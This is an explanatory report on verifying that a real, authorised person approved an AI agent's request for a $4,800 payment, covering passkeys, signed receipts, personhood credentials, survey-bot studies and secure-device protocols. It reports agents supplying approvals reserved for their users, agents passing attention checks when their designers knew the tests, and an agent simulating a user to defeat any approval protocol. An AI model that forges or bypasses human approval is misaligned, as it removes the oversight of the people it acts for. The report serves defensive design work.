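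An automated answer can also go against the user's wishes. The faulty script that turns a refusal into an acceptance would do this by accident. An agent can do it too. *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which agents supplied approvals reserved for their users. Such an approval is unconnected to any decision by the user, who may have said no.

These distinctions affect who is responsible for the payment. It is fair to ask the finance manager to defend her own rule, but not an approval she refused to give. If a vendor's hidden handler gave the answer, the vendor is responsible.

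### The $4,800 payment by each route

The table shows the payment going through several of these routes. In each row with an approval, the payments service receives `"action": "accept"` and `"release": true`.

| What happened on the client's side | Who or what decided | What the payments service receives |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents passed the question on, and the finance manager approved | The finance manager, about this payment | "Accept", release true |
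| The accounts agent applied her rule for orders below $5,000 | The finance manager, in advance | "Accept", release true |
| The vendor's handler accepts every request | The vendor's developer | "Accept", release true |
| A hook from a plugin answered before any dialog opened | The plugin's author | "Accept", release true |
| The accounts agent's callback asked a language model | The model | "Accept", release true |
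| She declined, and a faulty script changed her answer | Nobody | "Accept", release true |
| She declined, and both agents passed on her refusal | The finance manager, about this payment | "Decline" |
| A hook declined the request without showing it to her | The hook's author | "Decline" |

Response time is a weak clue. A reply within 50 milliseconds is unlikely to come from a person, but a script can wait a minute before answering.

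The client's own records may help distinguish some of these cases. In debugging mode, for example, Claude Code logs that a hook resolved an elicitation. The payments service could demand such a log after a dispute, but that would be too late to stop the payment. The service would also have to trust that the purchasing agent's operator had not edited the file.

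## What makes an answer an accountable person's own?

The payments service requires a person to approve the $4,800. "A person approved this" sounds like a single fact, but it combines at least six claims:

1. A human acted. Somebody did something deliberate to give the answer, such as clicking, typing or speaking.
2. It was this particular human. The person who acted was the finance manager, and not a colleague or a stranger.
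3. The act concerned this exact request. She was approving $4,800 to Harrow Office Supply, and not a login, another invoice or a general policy.
4. The act was recent. The facts she relied on had not changed by the time the service used her answer.
5. The person had authority. The company had given her the power to commit it to this payment and had not withdrawn it.
6. The person understood. She knew what she was approving and what would follow from it.

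Evidence for one claim can be irrelevant to another. For example, a fingerprint may help show who acted, but it has no bearing on whether that person was allowed to spend the money.

### What could count as evidence

The best evidence that a human acted is a physical gesture that software can't make. WebAuthn, the web standard behind passkeys, includes a "test of user presence". W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026) describes this as typically a touch on the authenticator, the phone or security key that holds the signing key. The test gives a yes or no result, which is the same whoever touches the device. NIST's *Glossary* explains that without such a step, malware on a computer could use the authenticator without its owner's knowledge. The evidence depends on the assumption that an agent cannot press the button. Breckenridge and colleagues make that assumption in their work on approvals that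 agents can't bypass, but they concede that a motivated person could rig up a machine to press it.

To show that the answer came from the finance manager, the service needs two checks. Somebody must have confirmed who she was when she registered her key, which NIST calls identity proofing. Her device must then check that the same person is using the key now. WebAuthn's "user verification" does this with a PIN or a biometric such as a fingerprint. It indicates that the same user came back, but W3C cautions that it does not give the service a concrete identification. "The same user" can also be several people if they know the same PIN or have all registered fingerprints on one device.

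A strong login shows who is present but not what she is agreeing to. Her device can tie her approval to the exact request by signing a hash of the payee, the amount and the other details. The payments service then checks the signed hash against the payment it is about to make.

The service can check that an answer is recent by including a nonce in the request and setting a short deadline. A date that the signer's software supplies is weaker evidence, because a thief who has copied the key can backdate a signature. NIST warns that people who must prove their presence too often find workarounds, such as caching the PIN or other factor that activates the authenticator. The presence check then succeeds whether or not anyone is there, so it shows neither that the person meant to act nor when they last did.

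Evidence of authority has to come from the company. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from a vendor of authority-checking software, gives the example of a finance director whose delegation the company has amended. Her signature is still genuine, so the service has to check the current record of who may approve what. The service must also control who counts as an approver, because if the purchasing agent could nominate one, it could choose any willing person with a valid key.

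The hardest claim to support is that the person understood what they were approving. W3C defines user consent as including "reading and understanding prompts", and describes a gesture as a common way to indicate consent, but people can make the gesture without reading anything. The wording of the screen is some evidence of understanding. A useful test, suggested by *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), is whether a non-expert could understand from the approval what authority they are lending. A clear screen makes understanding possible, but the person may still not read it.

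A system can store evidence for several of the claims in separate fields. *ANASSA* (2026), an architecture for AI agents that carry out spatial tasks, records the approver's identity or role, the time, the decision, the evidence they viewed and the exact revision of the plan they authorised. An auditor could then find that the right person approved the right plan at the right time but never opened the supporting documents, which a single field marked "approved" would not show.

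### A proposal that lists its exclusions

*Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) proposes a signed record of approval called an EP receipt, after the author's EMILIA Protocol. The signature, made with the approver's own key, covers a hash of the action together with a nonce and an expiry time. The document is an individual Internet-Draft, a work in progress with no standing as an internet standard. It is unusually explicit about what the receipt does not prove.

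The receipt can show that a key registered to "jchen-controller" signed the payment. The draft does not cover proof that this label belongs to a human called Jordan Chen, because that link comes from a directory of approvers that the company is meant to control. If an administrator registered the wrong person's key under that name, every later receipt would be cryptographically valid but name the wrong person.

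Schrock also excludes comprehension, legality, safety and execution, so a valid receipt doesn't show that the approver understood the payment, that the payment was lawful or wise, or that the money moved. An optional extension can tie the signature to the text that the approver's software was supposed to display, but this doesn't prove that the text appeared on the screen or that the approver understood it.

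The next revision, Schrock's *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), addresses understanding by advising companies to monitor how long people take to sign, how often they refuse, and whether they notice wrong details in drills they have agreed to. These measurements describe a person's habits. If the finance manager signs everything within a second, she probably isn't reading, but a two-minute delay on the Harrow payment could mean careful thought or a phone call.

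The revision also lists situations that the receipt cannot prevent, including collusion between approvers, one person controlling several registered identities, and coercion of an approver. Coercion shows that even the six claims are incomplete, because a finance manager under threat could satisfy all of them, yet few people would call the answer her own.

### Six hard cases

Suppose that last week the finance manager set her standing rule for orders below $5,000. Setting the rule was her own act, and if she signed it, the service can check that it was hers. But she acted before the question was asked, and her act did not concern this payment. Her authority may also have changed. If the company cut her limit to $3,000 on Monday, the rule can no longer authorize a payment of $4,800, since she can't pass on more authority than she has. The design by Blackburn and colleagues would also stop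 this payment, because the payee is new. Their agent works alone within limits that a person has granted, but a payment to a new payee falls outside those limits and requires a person's approval of that exact transaction.

In the next case, an assistant has the manager's phone, knows her PIN, and approves the request after reading it. A human acted on the right request at the right time, and the device reports a verified user, so the service would naturally conclude that the manager had approved. The assistant may understand the purchase better than she does, because he ordered the furniture. His authority depends on whether she asked him to approve it and whether the company allows her to delegate that decision. The signature doesn't show whether he had that authority, because it would be the same if he had taken the phone from her desk without asking.

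If a service checks only that a human answered, a contractor paid to press "approve" would satisfy it. Suppose the purchasing agent's vendor employs such a contractor to approve requests for all its customers. He sees the $4,800 request and approves it within a second. He has no authority from the accounts department's company and no reason to care whether Harrow is a real supplier. If the company had hired him and registered him as an approver, he would have authority and his name would be on record, but he might not read the requests any more carefully.

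Dictation separates the person who decides from whatever enters the decision. *The Fabricated Front* (2026) applies the sociologist Erving Goffman's terms for these roles to the use of AI at work. The animator delivers an utterance, the author composes it, and the principal is the person whose position it states. A press secretary, for example, delivers a speechwriter's words on behalf of an office. If the finance manager hears the full question, says "yes, pay Harrow the $4,800" and has her agent fill in the form, the decision is hers and the agent is only the animator. But the service can't distinguish her answer from one that the agent invented, or tell whether the agent read her the whole question.

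A disabled user may also rely on software to enter an answer. She might select "approve" with an eye tracker or a single switch, which assistive software would turn into a click. All six claims can be true of her answer. A service that treated every software-generated click as an agent's would wrongly reject her answer, and one that required a fingerprint or a touch might shut her out. W3C allows for ways of showing presence other than touch, but her device may not offer one she can use. Whether the answer is her own depends on whether the software conveyed her choice or made one for her, which can be hard to tell when the software guesses at unclear speech or completes her sentences.

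Finally, the finance manager may ask a language model whether to approve, read "yes, this looks routine" and tap to approve. In Goffman's terms, the model is the author of the answer and she is its animator, the role the agent had in the dictation case. She is still the principal, because she could have refused, and managers routinely act on advice from lawyers and accountants without passing responsibility to them. But if she read only the model's reply, she may not understand what she approved. She may know nothing about the supplier, and her tap would still be as valid as one made after an hour of checking.

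The table applies the claims to the facts of each case, which the payments service may be unable to see.

| Case | A human acted | This particular human | This exact request | Recent | Authority | Understood | Who is accountable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule set last week | Only to set the rule | Yes, as the rule's author | No | No | If the rule covers new suppliers and her limit still allows it | The rule, but not this payment | The manager, within the rule's limits |
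| Assistant with the manager's phone | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Only if she validly delegated it | Possibly | The assistant, and the manager if she delegated |
| Vendor's paid contractor | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Probably not | Nobody at the company; perhaps the vendor |
| Answer dictated to an agent | Yes | Yes | If the agent read out the full question | Yes | Yes | If the agent read out the full question | The manager, for what she said |
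| Input through assistive software | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | The user |
| Model consulted before tapping | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Uncertain | The manager |

### Humanness and accountability

The contractor is human, but nobody can be held accountable for his answer. If the vendor had found him through an anonymous online marketplace, the payments service might know that a human had tapped and still have nobody to ask about a fraudulent supplier. A lasting pseudonym would help a little, since the service could recognise him if he returned and refuse to deal with him. But the service could not recover the $4,800 from a pseudonym, and the company could rightly object that the contractor had never acted on its behalf.

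An answer can also be a person's own when no human acted on the request. Suppose the finance manager signs a mandate that lets her agent release first payments of up to $5,000 to office suppliers until the end of the month. The Harrow request arrives at night, and the agent approves it in 50 milliseconds. The payment falls within limits that she chose and signed, so even if she regrets how wide they were, she can't fairly claim that the agent acted without her permission.

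Two proposals describe ways to record this kind of responsibility without treating the software as a person. *Authority-Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (2026) keeps one group of fields for the agent that acted and another for the named human owner and the body that approved the agent's mandate. An investigator can then find out both which program made a payment and who answers for it. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a work on legal liability for AI agents, describes how an investigator could follow the chain of delegation from the signature on an action back to a human principal. This identifies someone to hold responsible even if nobody was monitoring the agent when it acted.

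There is still a good argument for requiring a human act. Breckenridge and colleagues consider a person who hands approvals to an agent out of laziness, or so that she can blame it for any damage. Their stronger security goal is meant to prevent this by ensuring that the agent can't approve even with the person's help. A signed mandate also makes it harder for her to blame the agent, because it records that she gave it permission. But the mandate can't replace a fresh look at the supplier. If the payments service asks about first payments so that somebody will notice a fake company, a mandate gives the service a person to blame after a fraud but doesn't help prevent one.

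A service should therefore request proof that fits its reason for asking. A website that offers one free trial per person needs to know that each applicant is a different human, but has little need for their names. The payments service needs a named person with authority. If it only needs to establish who is accountable for the money, it could accept the agent's midnight approval under a signed mandate and reject the contractor's tap.

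## Can a service recognise a human without knowing which one?

A service that needs to check that someone is human, but not who they are, can look for signs of human behaviour or ask for a credential that an institution issues only to people. Behavioural tests work fairly well on a web page that the service controls, but an agent protocol transmits almost none of the behaviour they rely on. The protocol can transmit a credential, though this may show only that a person enrolled at some point.

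### Puzzles, attention checks and typing

The best-known behavioural test is the CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. Early versions showed distorted letters that software could not reliably read. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues judged in *Personhood credentials* (2024) that such tests were no longer a robust defence on their own, because AI systems had learned to solve them.

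Online surveys provide the best evidence on newer tests. A researcher who pays people to fill in a questionnaire has much the same problem as the payments service, since the answers arrive over a network from someone the researcher can't see. Researchers long relied on attention checks, questions that anyone who reads the instructions will get right. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* points out that these checks were a defence against careless people, and that language models follow complex instructions reliably. As another safeguard, researchers asked participants to answer in their own words. According to *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence*, they had expected to spot a machine's answer easily.

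Participants soon began to use language models themselves. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) cites a 2024 sample from Prolific, a company that recruits paid participants, in which 34.3% said they had used AI to answer open-ended questions. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a later Prolific pilot in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste text on a page with an open-ended question. This is weaker evidence of AI use, since people also copy text for other reasons.

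Westwood went further and built a program that took entire surveys as an invented person with an age, an income and a home state. OpenAI's o4-mini language model chose the answers. The program passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. One question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, and the program typed 17 every time. Like an `answeredBy` field, that question relies on the answerer to be honest. One flaw was that the program named 74.8% of US state capitals correctly, which Westwood considers unrealistically high for a typical respondent.

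The experiment showed what software could do in 2025, but not how often anyone was doing it. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood's article and two later ones overstate the case and conflate different risks. The journal that published Westwood's study rejected their reply. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, so they have a stake in the question, but they are right to distinguish a possible threat from a common one.

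Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, measured how common it was for AI agents to answer online surveys. They put 12 detection tests into one survey and gave it to 211 people in person, to several kinds of AI agent, and to 893 respondents on seven online platforms. Some tests were useless because more than 16% of the people failed them, and others because hardly any agents did. Five tests separated people from agents well, and the best of these was based on how the respondent typed.

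| Who took the survey | Failed the typing test | Failed at least one of the five best tests |
|---|---|---|
| People tested in person | 0% | 2.4% |
| Respondents on Prolific | 1.5% | 6.0% |
| Respondents on MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small tasks | 37.0% | 41.0% |
| Commercial agents with simple instructions | 100% | 100% |
| A commercial agent, ChatGPT Atlas, with a person's help | 63.3% | 66.7% |
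| Agents whose designers did not know the tests | 100% | 100% |
| An agent whose designer knew the tests | 0% | 0% (on four tests) |

A pass is evidence of a human to the extent that people pass more often than software does. It was very strong evidence against the commercial agents with simple instructions, because 97.6% of the people passed and none of those agents did. It was worthless against the agent in the last row, which passed the four tests it attempted in every run, while 2.4% of the people failed at least one of the same four.

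Zhang and colleagues doubt that many such agents take surveys, because theirs cost $6.23 a run to earn a $1 fee and took 22.5 minutes where people took about eight. This reasoning doesn't apply to the payments service, where someone attempting a fraudulent $4,800 payment would gladly spend $6.23 on it. At a 2.4% failure rate, the tests would also cause the service to reject about 24 of every 1,000 genuine approvals.

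### Only a delay reaches the payments service

A typing test needs a page that records keystrokes, but the finance manager types her answer to the accounts agent, so her hesitation, spelling and mouse movements all stay on the client's side.

The payments service has only the delay before the answer left to observe, but that delay combines the network's delay, the time both agents spent on the message and the time any person took. A reply after eleven minutes could mean that the manager came out of a meeting or that an agent was busy with other work.

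Timing can mislead even when a service sees every step. In *Proof-of-Agentness*, Xu and Li (2026) recorded 720 visits to a test shopping site by twelve people, simple scripts and AI agents. The median visit lasted 4 seconds for scripts, 39 seconds for people and 44 seconds for agents, so speed exposed the scripts but not the agents. Xu and Li also consider timing unreliable because it is easy to alter.

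Behavioural tests can also wrongly reject a human answer. If the manager approves the payment and both agents faithfully pass her answer on, a perfect detector would correctly identify software as the sender, which the payments service already knew. One of the effective survey tests hid an instruction in text that only software would read. If an input request contained such text, an agent that was only relaying the question to the manager would read it too, so its reaction wouldn't show who had made the decision.

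The payments service could add an attention check to its form, such as "Which supplier will receive this money?" This would stop a handler that accepts every request without reading it, but not a language model, which can find the supplier's name in the message as easily as the manager can.

URL mode gives the service its own web page, where it can again observe some of the respondent's behaviour. But the commercial agents in the survey experiment could open and complete web pages, so the service would again have to rely on tests that work only while the agents don't know about them.

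### How a personhood credential works

Adler and colleagues propose a personhood credential, which relies on AI being unable to appear in person as a human or break sound cryptography. An issuer checks offline that somebody is a real person, and cryptography lets that person prove the result to online services. The proposal requires that an issuer give each person at most one credential, and that nobody be able to use the credential to trace what its holder does.

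Adler and colleagues leave the detailed construction open. In one common design, the finance manager would get and use a credential like this:

1. She enrols with an issuer, perhaps a government office that already knows her tax number. The issuer checks that she is a real person and has not received a credential from it before.
2. Her phone creates a long random secret, *k*. The issuer certifies the secret without learning it.
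3. A service asks for proof of personhood. Her phone computes a pseudonym for that service, *n* = H(*k*, service name), where H is a hash function.
4. The phone sends *n* with a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that convinces the service that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The statement here is that *n* comes from a secret that the issuer certified.
5. The service checks the proof and looks up how often it has seen *n*. A site that offers one free trial per person would refuse a second request from the same pseudonym.
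6. After a set period the credential expires, or the issuer asks her to show again that she is its holder.

The same secret and the same service always produce the same *n*, so the free-trial site can recognise her without learning her name. A second service gets a different *n*, and the two can't tell from their records that they have the same customer. The issuer can't trace her either, since it never learned *k*.

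A unique email address or a hardware security key can't offer a website this much, because one person can easily acquire several of them. Adler and colleagues designed the credential mainly to counter large numbers of fake accounts, so they wanted each person to have only one. The payments service, however, needs to know whether somebody with authority looked at this payment.

For that purpose, the proof would have to cover a hash of the payment and a fresh nonce. Even then, it would show only that a device with a certified secret took part. If the phone produces proofs whenever the accounts agent requests them, the manager could be asleep. Only a check at the moment of use, such as a face scan, would indicate that a person was there.

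### World's tools for agents and approvals

The most prominent system of this kind is World ID, from World (formerly Worldcoin), a company that OpenAI's Sam Altman co-founded. The Paypers' *Tools for Humanity's AgentKit verifies humans in AI commerce* describes the strongest form of enrolment, in which a device called the Orb scans a person's iris and converts the scan into an encrypted code. In 2026 World extended the system to AI agents with a toolkit called AgentKit, which offers both delegation and approval. These two give the payments service very different evidence.

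With delegation, a person attaches proof of personhood to an agent in advance. Unchained's *World expands AgentKit* explains that users generate a key and link it to an agent such as Claude Code or Codex, so that websites can confirm a verified human is behind the agent. AiNews' *World ID Expands Human Verification for AI Agents and Apps* gives the example of Exa, a search company that lets each verified agent make 100 free requests a month. Delegation suits Exa because the company wants to stop one person from claiming thousands of free allowances and doesn't need anyone to approve each search. If the purchasing agent attached a delegated World ID to its "accept", that would show the payments service only that some person had once linked the agent, not whether anyone had seen the question about Harrow.

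With approval, the agent's workflow stops and asks for a new proof. World announced such a step in April 2026 for developers who use a toolkit from Vercel, a web-development company, and said it was already live. The workflow's records show each verification. According to AiNews, the proof shows that a unique human authorised a specific action, and others can check it later. This is much closer to what the payments service needs, but the proof goes to whoever built the step into the workflow. If that is the accounts department, the payments service would still receive an ordinary "accept", since MCP's reply has no standard field for the proof. The service would have to request the proof itself, perhaps through a text field or on its own page.

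The settings for an approval can weaken it. ClawHub's *AgentKit* documents a volunteer's test version of a plugin for the agent program OpenClaw. The plugin pauses chosen tools until a person approves through World. To reduce interruptions, it can let one approval cover a whole session, which lasts 30 minutes in the sample settings. If the payment tool ran under those settings, the manager could approve a $40 order at 14:00 and the agent could pay Harrow $4,800 at 14:20 without asking her again. The log would correctly show only that a verified human had given an earlier approval.

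Okta, which sells login systems to companies, plans a product called Human Principal that would tell a service whether a human is behind an agent. World expects to be one of the first to supply proof for it, but cautions that its statements about future products are not commitments.

### Sale, exclusion, biometrics and the issuer's power

People can lend or sell whatever proves that they are human. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that a researcher, Litman, found Facebook posts in which people bought and sold the identification numbers of MTurk workers. Personhood credentials limit this trade, because each seller has only one credential per issuer and a service can block that credential's pseudonym after abuse. Regular re-authentication also makes a sold credential less useful. These limits would seriously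 hamper somebody who needed 10,000 accounts, but somebody making a fraudulent payment needs only one. A face check at the time of use would stop a thief, but not the vendor's contractor, who is paid to look into the camera and press "approve".

A second objection is that people without a credential would lose access to services. World has struggled to persuade ordinary internet users to sign up, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). Adler and colleagues recommend several issuers with different methods, so that somebody without a government document could enrol in another way. But this weakens the limit of one pseudonym per person, because a determined person could hold five pseudonyms at a service that accepts credentials from five issuers. The payments service could accept this, because it isn't counting people. However, if the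 finance manager had no credential, the company would have to find another approver.

Biometric enrolment worries people partly because nobody can replace an iris after a leak. An issuer that relies on iris scans must also keep something derived from them to tell whether a newcomer has enrolled before. World says a foundation behind the project has released a system to protect iris codes with secure multi-party computation, in which several computers work on data together without revealing their parts to each other. Adler and colleagues reply that a personhood credential need not involve biometrics, and give tax numbers as an alternative. An employer has even less reason to require an iris scan, since it already knows its finance manager is a person.

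The power of issuers is harder to limit. A service that checks a proof learns that the issuer certified a secret, but has to trust that the issuer checked properly. A corrupt issuer could certify people who don't exist, or refuse or exclude real people, who would not be helped by the cryptography that prevents it from tracking them. The main remedy Adler and colleagues offer is competition between issuers, which works only if services accept more than one. There is also a possible conflict of interest. Two of the 2024 proposal's three corresponding authors worked at OpenAI, and people can now use World's credential to vouch for OpenAI's Codex. These links don't make the proposal's argument wrong, but they are a good reason to want issuers that have no connection to companies that sell agents.

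### Proof that a model took part

Xu and Li propose the reverse test, a "proof of agentness" that gives a service evidence that a language model, rather than a simple script, took part in an interaction. They reason that a script can send junk requests almost for free, while a model uses paid computing time on each one, so a site that welcomes agents might still want to keep scripts out.

In Xu and Li's main test, the service generates a report of several hundred words from a private template and asks a question about it. Eight language models were each given the same 100 questions and answered 772 of the 800 correctly (96.5%), using an average of 1,647 tokens, the units of text that models process. Two scripts that matched keywords and patterns scored 21% and 4% on those questions. The comparison covers only simple scripts. Xu and Li also acknowledge that a client could use a model to pass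 the test and then let a script do everything else.

A service could use such a test to screen out handlers that accept every request without reading it. For a question about a date format, an answer from any model that understood it might be enough. The service could not use the test to find humans by elimination, because a client that fails may be a script and one that passes may be delivering a person's decision.

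### Which of the six claims gain support

Behaviour supports none of the six claims about an accountable answer when the answer arrives as an ordinary MCP reply. On a page that the service controls, behaviour gives some evidence that a human acted, but this evidence is weaker the more the other side knows about the tests. A personhood credential is harder to forge. It can also support the claims about the exact request and its timing if the system asks for a new proof each time.

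Neither method identifies the finance manager or shows her authority, but a company could fill part of that gap by registering her pseudonym with the payments service as an approver's. The service would then recognise an authorised person without knowing which one, and the company could name her if a dispute arose. This requires the pseudonym to stay the same from one approval to the next. To protect privacy, World's new version instead uses markers that AiNews describes as single-use. A service that sees a new marker each time would need another way to recognise her.

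| Claim | Behaviour on the service's own page | Personhood credential, new proof for this request | Personhood credential delegated to an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human acted | Some support, unless the software's designer knew the tests | If the system checks for a person at the time of use | Only to link the agent |
| It was this particular human | No | Only if the company has registered her pseudonym | No |
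| The act concerned this exact request | Someone or something answered on the page that showed it | If the proof covers a hash of the request | No |
| The act was recent | Yes | If the proof covers a fresh nonce | No |
| The person had authority | No | Only through the company's registration | No |
| The person understood | A question about the payment tests this, but a model can answer it | No | No |

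## Which channels and devices can show that a person answered?

Evidence that a person approved the $4,800 has to come through a channel the purchasing agent cannot use or from a device it cannot operate. MCP already offers an alternative channel, URL mode, which moves the question from a form in the client to a web page.

### What URL mode protects

*URL Mode Elicitation for secure out-of-band interactions* (Barbettini and Dawson, 2025) proposed URL mode for exchanges the client should not see, such as entering an API key, connecting a server to the user's account with another company, or making a payment.

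The protection depends on rules for both sides. A client must show the user the full address and get consent before it opens the page. It must not fetch the page in advance, and must open the page where neither the client nor its language model can read the contents or what the user types. For iPhone apps, Model Context Protocol allows one of Apple's built-in ways to show a web page, but not another that gives the app access to the page.

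The server must keep secrets and ready-made logins out of the page's address, because a dishonest client could use them to impersonate the user. It must also check that whoever opens the page is the user whose client started the request, since anyone can forward a link. Servers commonly do this by comparing the account in the client's login with the account in the browser's session cookie, a token left by an earlier login.

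In the $4,800 chain, this check could wrongly reject the finance manager. If the purchasing agent logged in to the payments service under its vendor's account, the finance manager's account would not match. To prevent this, either the company would need its own account with the payments service, or the service would need a separate list of people who may approve.

These rules control who can see the page and which account it belongs to, but they don't show that a person pressed the button. The service can't observe how the client opened the page, and a session cookie shows only that somebody once logged in with that browser. If the accounts agent operates the manager's browser for her, the service receives its clicks under her account.

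In URL mode, the client's "accept" signals only consent to open the page, so it can't show that a person answered there. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) used to let servers notify the client when the user had finished on the page, but the July 2026 version removed that notification. The client now repeats its call, and the server checks the returned bookmark or its own records to see whether the user has finished. The Agent Client Protocol kept the notification, but the asking agent sends it to the client, so the agent learns nothing new from it. MCP's newer arrangement works well for an approval because the payments service can base its decision on a record it made itself.

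Other separate channels have the same weakness as the web page. A code sent to the finance manager's inbox is useful evidence if she alone reads her email, but not if the accounts agent manages the inbox for her. Breckenridge and colleagues note that a browser stays logged in to many services at once, so a channel that looks separate to the service may end on the same computer as the agent. The service therefore needs some way to know where the channel ends.

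### A person, a server and an untrusted computer

Security researchers studied this problem before AI agents existed, because a virus on a home computer can also come between a customer and her bank. *A Complete Characterization of Secure Human-Server Communication* (Basin, Radomirović and Schläpfer, 2015) models the problem with four parties: a human, a server, a dishonest computer that they have to communicate through, and a trusted device. It shows which arrangements of links between the parties allow secure communication.

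Their model distinguishes four kinds of link. On an insecure link, an attacker can read and alter anything. On an authentic link, the attacker can read messages but cannot change or invent them. On a confidential link, the attacker cannot read messages but can insert messages of their own. A secure link is both authentic and confidential.

The human in the model has a perfect memory and can compare values and make up random ones, but cannot do cryptography unaided. Basin and colleagues made the memory unlimited because, if even this person cannot communicate securely without help, a real person can't either.

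The trusted device can be as simple as a sheet of paper. In one of their examples, an election authority gives each voter a sheet with a different random code beside each candidate's name. The voter types the code for her candidate into her computer, which passes it to the authority's server, and the server looks up the name. The code doesn't reveal her vote to the computer, and the computer can't switch her vote to another candidate because it doesn't have the other codes.

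A code sheet limits the voter to the choices printed on it. That suits an election, where the authority knows the candidates in advance, but the payments service could not have printed a code for a payment to Harrow before anyone proposed one. An approval device has to tie each answer to a particular request, because if the service gave the finance manager a sheet of general approval codes, the computer could use her next code for a different payment.

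### Completeness and approval-binding

Breckenridge and colleagues adapt this model to AI agents. The agent takes over the part of the dishonest computer, and the server becomes a service that must decide whether a person approved a message *m*, such as "release $4,800 to Harrow Office Supply". An approval protocol has three parts:

- Enrolment gives the service a verification key, *vk*.
- An approval of *m* gives the service a proof, π.
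- A check, Verify(*vk*, *m*, π), returns 1 if the service should accept the proof and 0 if it should not.

A good protocol needs two properties, completeness and approval-binding. Completeness means that if everyone follows the protocol, nobody interferes and the person approves *m*, then Verify(*vk*, *m*, π) = 1. Approval-binding means that, whatever the agent does, if it can produce a message *m\** and a proof π\* for which Verify(*vk*, *m\**, π\*) = 1, then the person saw a request for *m\** and approved it.

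Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a service can be complete by accepting every reply or approval-binding by rejecting every reply. The current MCP exchange resembles the service that accepts every reply, because any well-formed "accept" is sufficient.

### Why no message format can solve the problem

Suppose a protocol is complete, and everything the finance manager sends to the payments service passes through a computer the agent controls. The agent could run a simulation of the manager on that computer. Whenever the protocol sends her a message, the simulation receives it and gives the reply she would have given if she approved.

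The service would then receive exactly the messages that an honest computer would have sent on behalf of a willing manager. Because the protocol is complete, the service must accept them. But the manager has approved nothing and may not know that there was a request, so the protocol is not approval-binding. Breckenridge and colleagues prove this as a theorem for every protocol in this arrangement. A longer code, a better form or another round of questions would not help, because the simulation could answer those too.

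The proof would hold even if the manager could compute digital signatures in her head, because she starts without a secret and anything she learns during enrolment also passes through the agent's computer. The theorem would not cover her if she had agreed a password in person at a bank branch, but the agent would learn that password the first time she typed it. One-time codes avoid this problem, which is why the older model counts a printed list of them as a trusted device.

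The theorem assumes that the agent has complete control of the computer, which is often untrue. Companies restrict what their agents can open, run them in sandboxes and screen their inputs for malicious instructions, and Breckenridge and colleagues accept that these defences are effective in many cases. But the payments service can't detect any of them. The accounts department may manage its agents well, but nothing in the reply shows this, so the service would have to rely on the company's reputation.

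For form-mode elicitation, the assumption of complete control is realistic, because the purchasing agent can write the answer without breaking into anything.

### What a trusted device has to do

The service can use a trusted device to tell the person from the agent, but only if both of the device's links are good enough. Breckenridge and colleagues prove that the two conditions in the table are necessary and sufficient. A device has to meet the condition in each row in at least one of the two ways.

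| Link | A message that the agent cannot read | A message that the agent cannot forge |
|---|---|---|
| Between the person and the device | The device shows the person something in private | The person gives the device an input that software can't imitate |
| Between the device and the service | The service sends the device a secret | The device sends the service a message that only it could have made |

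If the link between the device and the person is inadequate, the agent can pose as the person and approve the request on the device. If the link between the device and the service is inadequate, the agent can pose as the device and enrol its own key. Giving the finance manager a secure device is therefore not enough, because the payments service also needs a way to verify that the key it enrolled came from that device.

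Most practical designs use the right-hand column for both links. With the manager's phone as the trusted device, enrolment could go like this:

1. The manager logs in to the payments service, ideally before any agent has access to her accounts. The service sends her phone a random challenge.
2. A secure chip in the phone generates a private key, *sk*, and the matching verification key, *vk*. The private key stays in the chip.
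3. The phone sends *vk* to the service with an attestation, which covers the challenge and shows that a genuine device created the key.
4. The service checks the attestation and stores *vk* under the manager's name.

When the Harrow payment comes up, the approval takes five steps:

1. The service writes the message *m*, with the supplier, the amount and a fresh nonce, and sends it to the phone.
2. The phone shows *m* on its own screen.
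3. The manager reads it and presses her finger to the sensor.
4. The chip computes the signature π = Sign(*sk*, *m*).
5. The phone returns π, and the service checks it against *vk* and its own copy of *m*.

Both agents could relay these messages without weakening the result. If one of them changed $4,800 to $48,000 on the way to the phone, the manager would see $48,000. If she approved it anyway, her signature would cover that amount and fail the check against the service's copy.

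The agents could still delay or lose a message, so a missing signature doesn't show that the manager refused. The definitions also don't require proof of a refusal, so an agent could return "decline" on its own initiative. That response would show only that the service had no approval.

A device with a private screen but no secure button can instead show the manager the payment with a random code beside it. If she agrees, she types the code into her ordinary computer. The device signs when it receives the code back with the same payment. The agent can't complete this exchange alone because it can't read the device's screen.

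The model has one person and one device, so it doesn't explain how the service knows whose phone it has enrolled. Breckenridge and colleagues treat this as part of the set-up, and suggest either enrolling from an earlier trustworthy session, as in the example, or having the device collect biometric information that the service can check.

### When the person wants to hand over the key

So far the finance manager has wanted to keep control, but she might be tired of interruptions and want her agent to approve everything. Breckenridge and colleagues call a protocol "weak" if it works only when the person keeps the key to herself, and "strong" if it also works when she tries to give the agent the power to approve.

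The difference depends on what the service can verify about the key:

| Key on the device | She keeps it to herself | She wants to give it to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| No attestation | Not enough | Not enough |
| Attestation, but she can copy the key | Enough | Not enough |
| Attestation that includes proof that nobody can extract the key | Enough | Enough |

Without an attestation, the service may have enrolled a key that the agent generated, so even an honest manager gets no protection. An attestation that a genuine device created the key solves that problem. But a manager who can copy the key out of the device can still paste it into the agent's settings. The service can rule this out only if the attestation also shows that the key cannot leave the device.

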